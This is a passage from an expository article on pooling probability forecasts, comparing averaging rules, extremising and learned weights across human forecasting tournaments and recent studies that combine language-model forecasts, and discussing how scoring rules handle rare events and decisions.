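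The geometric mean of the odds may do well largely because it usually lies further from 50% than the arithmetic mean, which helps when forecasters are underconfident. A follow-up analysis of the Metaculus questions applied extremising factors from 1 to 3 to both averages. With the best factor for each, the two had the same Brier score, and the geometric mean did better only on the logarithmic score. An arithmetic mean with the right amount of extremising would therefore have done almost as well on these questions.

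Corrections for one crowd's bias can also stop working. Simon M found that the geometric mean of the probabilities, without rescaling, did slightly better than the geometric mean of the odds. Leaving out the rescaling lowers the forecasts, and Metaculus users tended to overestimate the chance that something would happen. The advantage disappeared in a later rerun.

Seaver (1978) found little difference between the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of the odds for 11 groups of four people who answered 100 general knowledge questions. Their probabilities lay between 5% and 95%, a range where the two rules usually give similar results. For example, if four people say 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, the arithmetic mean is 75% and the geometric mean of the odds gives 77%.

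### Why averaging helps

In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues look for the reasons behind such results. They use four years of forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a team in geopolitical forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. With the BIN model, they estimate the bias, missing information and noise (reactions to irrelevant signals) of the individual forecasters and of the pooled forecast, then compare the two.

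Simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. For untrained people forecasting 30 days before the answer was known, the arithmetic mean improved the expected Brier score by 0.07 through lower noise. It also added bias towards 50% and discarded some information, which worsened the score by 0.02 and left a net gain of 0.05. Trimming removed most of the added bias, but Satopää and colleagues note that there is no principled way to choose how much to trim with only a single set of forecasts.

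They recommend averaging probits instead. The probit of a probability is the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. Averaging probits resembles averaging log-odds, but extreme opinions have less effect. For the earlier panel of five, which included an outlying 0.01%, the probit average gives 5.4%, compared with 3.5% for the geometric mean of the odds and 11.4% for the arithmetic mean. In the tournament data, the probit average cut noise without adding bias or losing much information.

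The choice of rule mattered least for the "superforecasters", the top 2% of forecasters the project picked each year. For them, the differences between averaging rules were small and not statistically significant. They probably knew much the same things, so their remaining disagreement was mostly noise, which any average reduces.

Averages treat all disagreement as noise, so they lose private information. The study also tested a Bayesian rule that estimates how much of the disagreement could be noise and usually extremises the rest. It did better than averaging for large crowds of untrained people working alone. When nearly all the forecasters came from one team, it did worse than the probit average because it treated some of the teammates' noise as private information. Prediction markets, where people bet on the outcome, improved accuracy more than any other method that needed no past data.

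Where past answers were available, Satopää and colleagues tried shifting and stretching the probit average to fit them, giving more weight to recent forecasts, and favoring accurate and active forecasters. The shift and stretch alone did about as well as combining all three. Like Simon M's results, this suggests that correcting a crowd's known biases can help more than using a more sophisticated average. But the stretch can overfit, and it added noise at long horizons.

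### Pooling several runs of one language model

Researchers now run similar tests on language models, which can produce many forecasts cheaply. A model often gives different probabilities when asked the same question twice. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that searches for news and makes ten separate forecasts for each question. The test used questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that collects unresolved questions and scores the forecasts once the answers are known.

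| Forecast | Brier score |
| --- | --- |
| One run, picked at random | 0.1199 |
| Median of ten | 0.1138 |
| Arithmetic mean of ten | 0.1140 |
| Mean without the highest and lowest | 0.1142 |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremised by 1.73 | 0.1085 |
| Arithmetic mean, extremised by 1.73 | 0.1076 |

The median, mean and trimmed mean score within 0.0004 of each other. Extremising improved the score by about as much as going from one run to ten, and the choice of starting average made little difference. The extremising factor came from Neyman and Roughgarden's theory, so the result is better evidence for extremising than if the factor had been fitted to these questions. The gain came mostly from forecasts between 20% and 40% or between 60% and 80%. Extremising makes a forecast worse when it is on the wrong side of 50%.

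The system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* makes five runs per question and records 50% for any run that fails. If the other four give 95%, one failed run lowers the arithmetic mean by 9 percentage points, to 86%, but lowers the mean of the log-odds by only about 4. Averaging log-odds resists these outliers well because 50% has log-odds of zero. It would be far more sensitive to failed runs that produced numbers close to 0% or 100%.

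### Pooling different models

Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 language models about questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. The models could not search the internet. Some questions had resolved before the models' training ended, so a model might have remembered the answer. The main test therefore used only 94 questions that resolved afterwards. Brier scores on those questions were:

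| | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten models run by AI companies | 0.312 | 0.343 | 0.360 |
| Five small models run locally | 0.340 | 0.354 | 0.378 |

This is the reverse of the order in the Metaculus data. But every score in the table is worse than 0.25, which the models could have achieved by answering 50% every time. They were overconfident about questions on which they knew little, so the rule that stayed closest to 50% scored best. Extremising would have worsened the scores. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) gives 2/k as the multiplier for the average log-odds of two sources that each exaggerate their log-odds by a factor k. If both exaggerate fourfold, the average should be halved, which moves the pooled forecast towards 50%.

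Douven also trained a logistic regression, which learns a weight for each model's forecast, on 160 earlier questions. It scored 0.241 on the 94 new ones, better than any single model or simple average but only slightly better than always forecasting 50%. Its weights had almost no relation to the models' accuracy and were larger for models whose errors differed from the rest. Nine of the 15 weights were negative. A formula that used only the difference between two models' forecasts did nearly as well, at 0.243. Douven takes this as a sign that the gain comes from complementary errors. Part of the gain may instead come from caution, because that formula can only give forecasts between 27% and 73%.

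Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, used much more data from ForecastBench, covering 70 model forecasters in 16 groups, with over 1,000 shared questions per group. They took all 1,121 pairs in which both models were weaker than the best one in their group, and measured how often the pair's pooled forecast had a Brier score at least as good as the best model's. They fitted the learned weights on half the questions and scored every rule on the other half.

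| Rule | Pairs that matched or beat the best model | Pairs that matched or beat both members |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear pool, learned weights | 28.1% | 95.7% |
| Log-odds pool, learned weights | 7.5% | 91.2% |
| Arithmetic mean | 6.2% | 65.7% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.6% | 61.5% |
| Harmonic mean | 4.1% | 58.7% |

The arithmetic mean did slightly better than the other equal-weight rules, but learning the weights helped much more. The learned linear rule can also correct models that overestimate how often things happen, because its weights need not add up to one. For example, weights of 0.4 and 0.4 turn a unanimous 10% into 8% and a unanimous 90% into 72%. The learned log-odds rule can only move a unanimous forecast towards or away from 50%. However, Peng and colleagues found that recalibrating the models one by one could not generally account for the gains. Their main test split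 the questions at random, so parts of one combined question could fall in both halves, which may make the learned rules look better than they are.

Combining more than two models helped little. With the learned linear rule, at least one pair matched or beat the best model in 11 of the 16 groups. The number was 12 with three models and 11 with four or five.

### Shared errors

This limit probably exists because different models make the same mistakes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that language models' errors are correlated, more strongly among more capable models. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives a minimum level of uncertainty that remains however many models one adds. A bias shared by a whole panel of human experts has the same effect.

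In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) tested ways to divide five forecasts per question among five models, using 113 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament. They scored all 101 allocations that took no more than three forecasts from one model. The best took two forecasts from a model they had trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate on its own, but leaving it out lowered the score by 1.7 points, on a scale where always saying 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because the two gave similar forecasts and could replace each other. They chose and scored the allocations on the same questions and gave no margins of error, so the ranking is more reliable than the numbers. The study does not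 compare pooling rules, since it used only a weighted arithmetic mean, kept between 5% and 95%.

The largest contests between people and machines don't compare pooling rules. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best forecasting bots on Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points. According to Metaculus's account of the spring contest, a team's forecast is the median for yes-or-no questions and the linear pool of the distributions for numerical ones. Metaculus tried different team sizes but no other rules. In spring the best bot alone trailed the professionals by 4.51 points, and teams of two to ten bots trailed by around 2. Larger teams did clearly worse as weaker bots joined. The median ignores a few wild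 forecasts, but it can't make up for a pool in which most members forecast poorly.

### Why the tests say little about small probabilities

The pooling rules differ most when some opinions are close to 0% or 100%, and the tests contain few such opinions. Seaver's groups stayed between 5% and 95%. Simon M's calculation covered forecasts from 1% to 99%. Satopää and colleagues replaced reports of 0% and 100% with 1% and 99%. On the panel of five, raising the outlying 0.01% to 1% closes more than half the gap between the geometric mean of the odds and the arithmetic mean.

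It also takes many forecasts of rare events to show which rule is better. Suppose one rule gives 1% to each of a set of independent events and another gives 0.1%. If none of the first 100 events happens, the odds in favour of the 0.1% rule rise by a factor of only 2.5. It takes about 330 events, with none happening, to raise them by a factor of 20. For 0.1% against 0.01%, the same shift takes more than 3,300.

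The Brier score barely separates a forecast of 1% from one of 0.1%. If 1% is right, a forecaster who says 0.1% loses an extra 0.00008 per question on average, about a hundredth of the gap between the geometric mean of the odds and the arithmetic mean on Metaculus. The logarithmic score separates them better, with an average extra penalty of 0.014. However, that average combines an extra loss of 2.3 on about one question in 100 with tiny gains on the others. In a set of 100 such questions, there is a 37% chance that none of the events happens, and then the forecaster who said 0.1% gets the better score.

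### Good scores and good decisions

A score treats every question as equally important, but decisions don't. Suppose someone can pay to prevent a loss, and the cost is a share t of that loss. Paying is worthwhile if the event's probability is above t. If the true probability is q and the forecast is p, the forecast leads to the wrong choice only when t lies between them, and the mistake then costs |q − t| times the loss. Averaged over all values of t from 0 to 1, the cost is

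(p − q)² / 2

which is half the extra Brier score. The Brier score therefore measures how useful a forecast is to someone whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. The logarithmic score corresponds to a different spread, in proportion to 1/(t(1 − t)), which gives a threshold of 1% about 25 times the weight of a threshold of 50%. Someone who has to decide whether a 0.5% risk justifies closing a dam is poorly served by an average over either spread.

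A rule can win a tournament and still be wrong for a particular purpose. Suppose a tournament has 900 ordinary questions and 100 about disasters that each have a 1% chance. One rule beats its rival by an average of 0.001 on the Brier score for the ordinary questions but gives each disaster 0.1%, while the rival correctly gives 1%. The first rule gains 0.9 on the ordinary questions and loses about 0.008 on the disasters, so it wins easily. An insurer who used it to price a £10 million policy against one of the disasters would expect to pay out £10,000 instead of £100,000. If an analyst used it as a prior, the posterior odds would also be about ten times too low.
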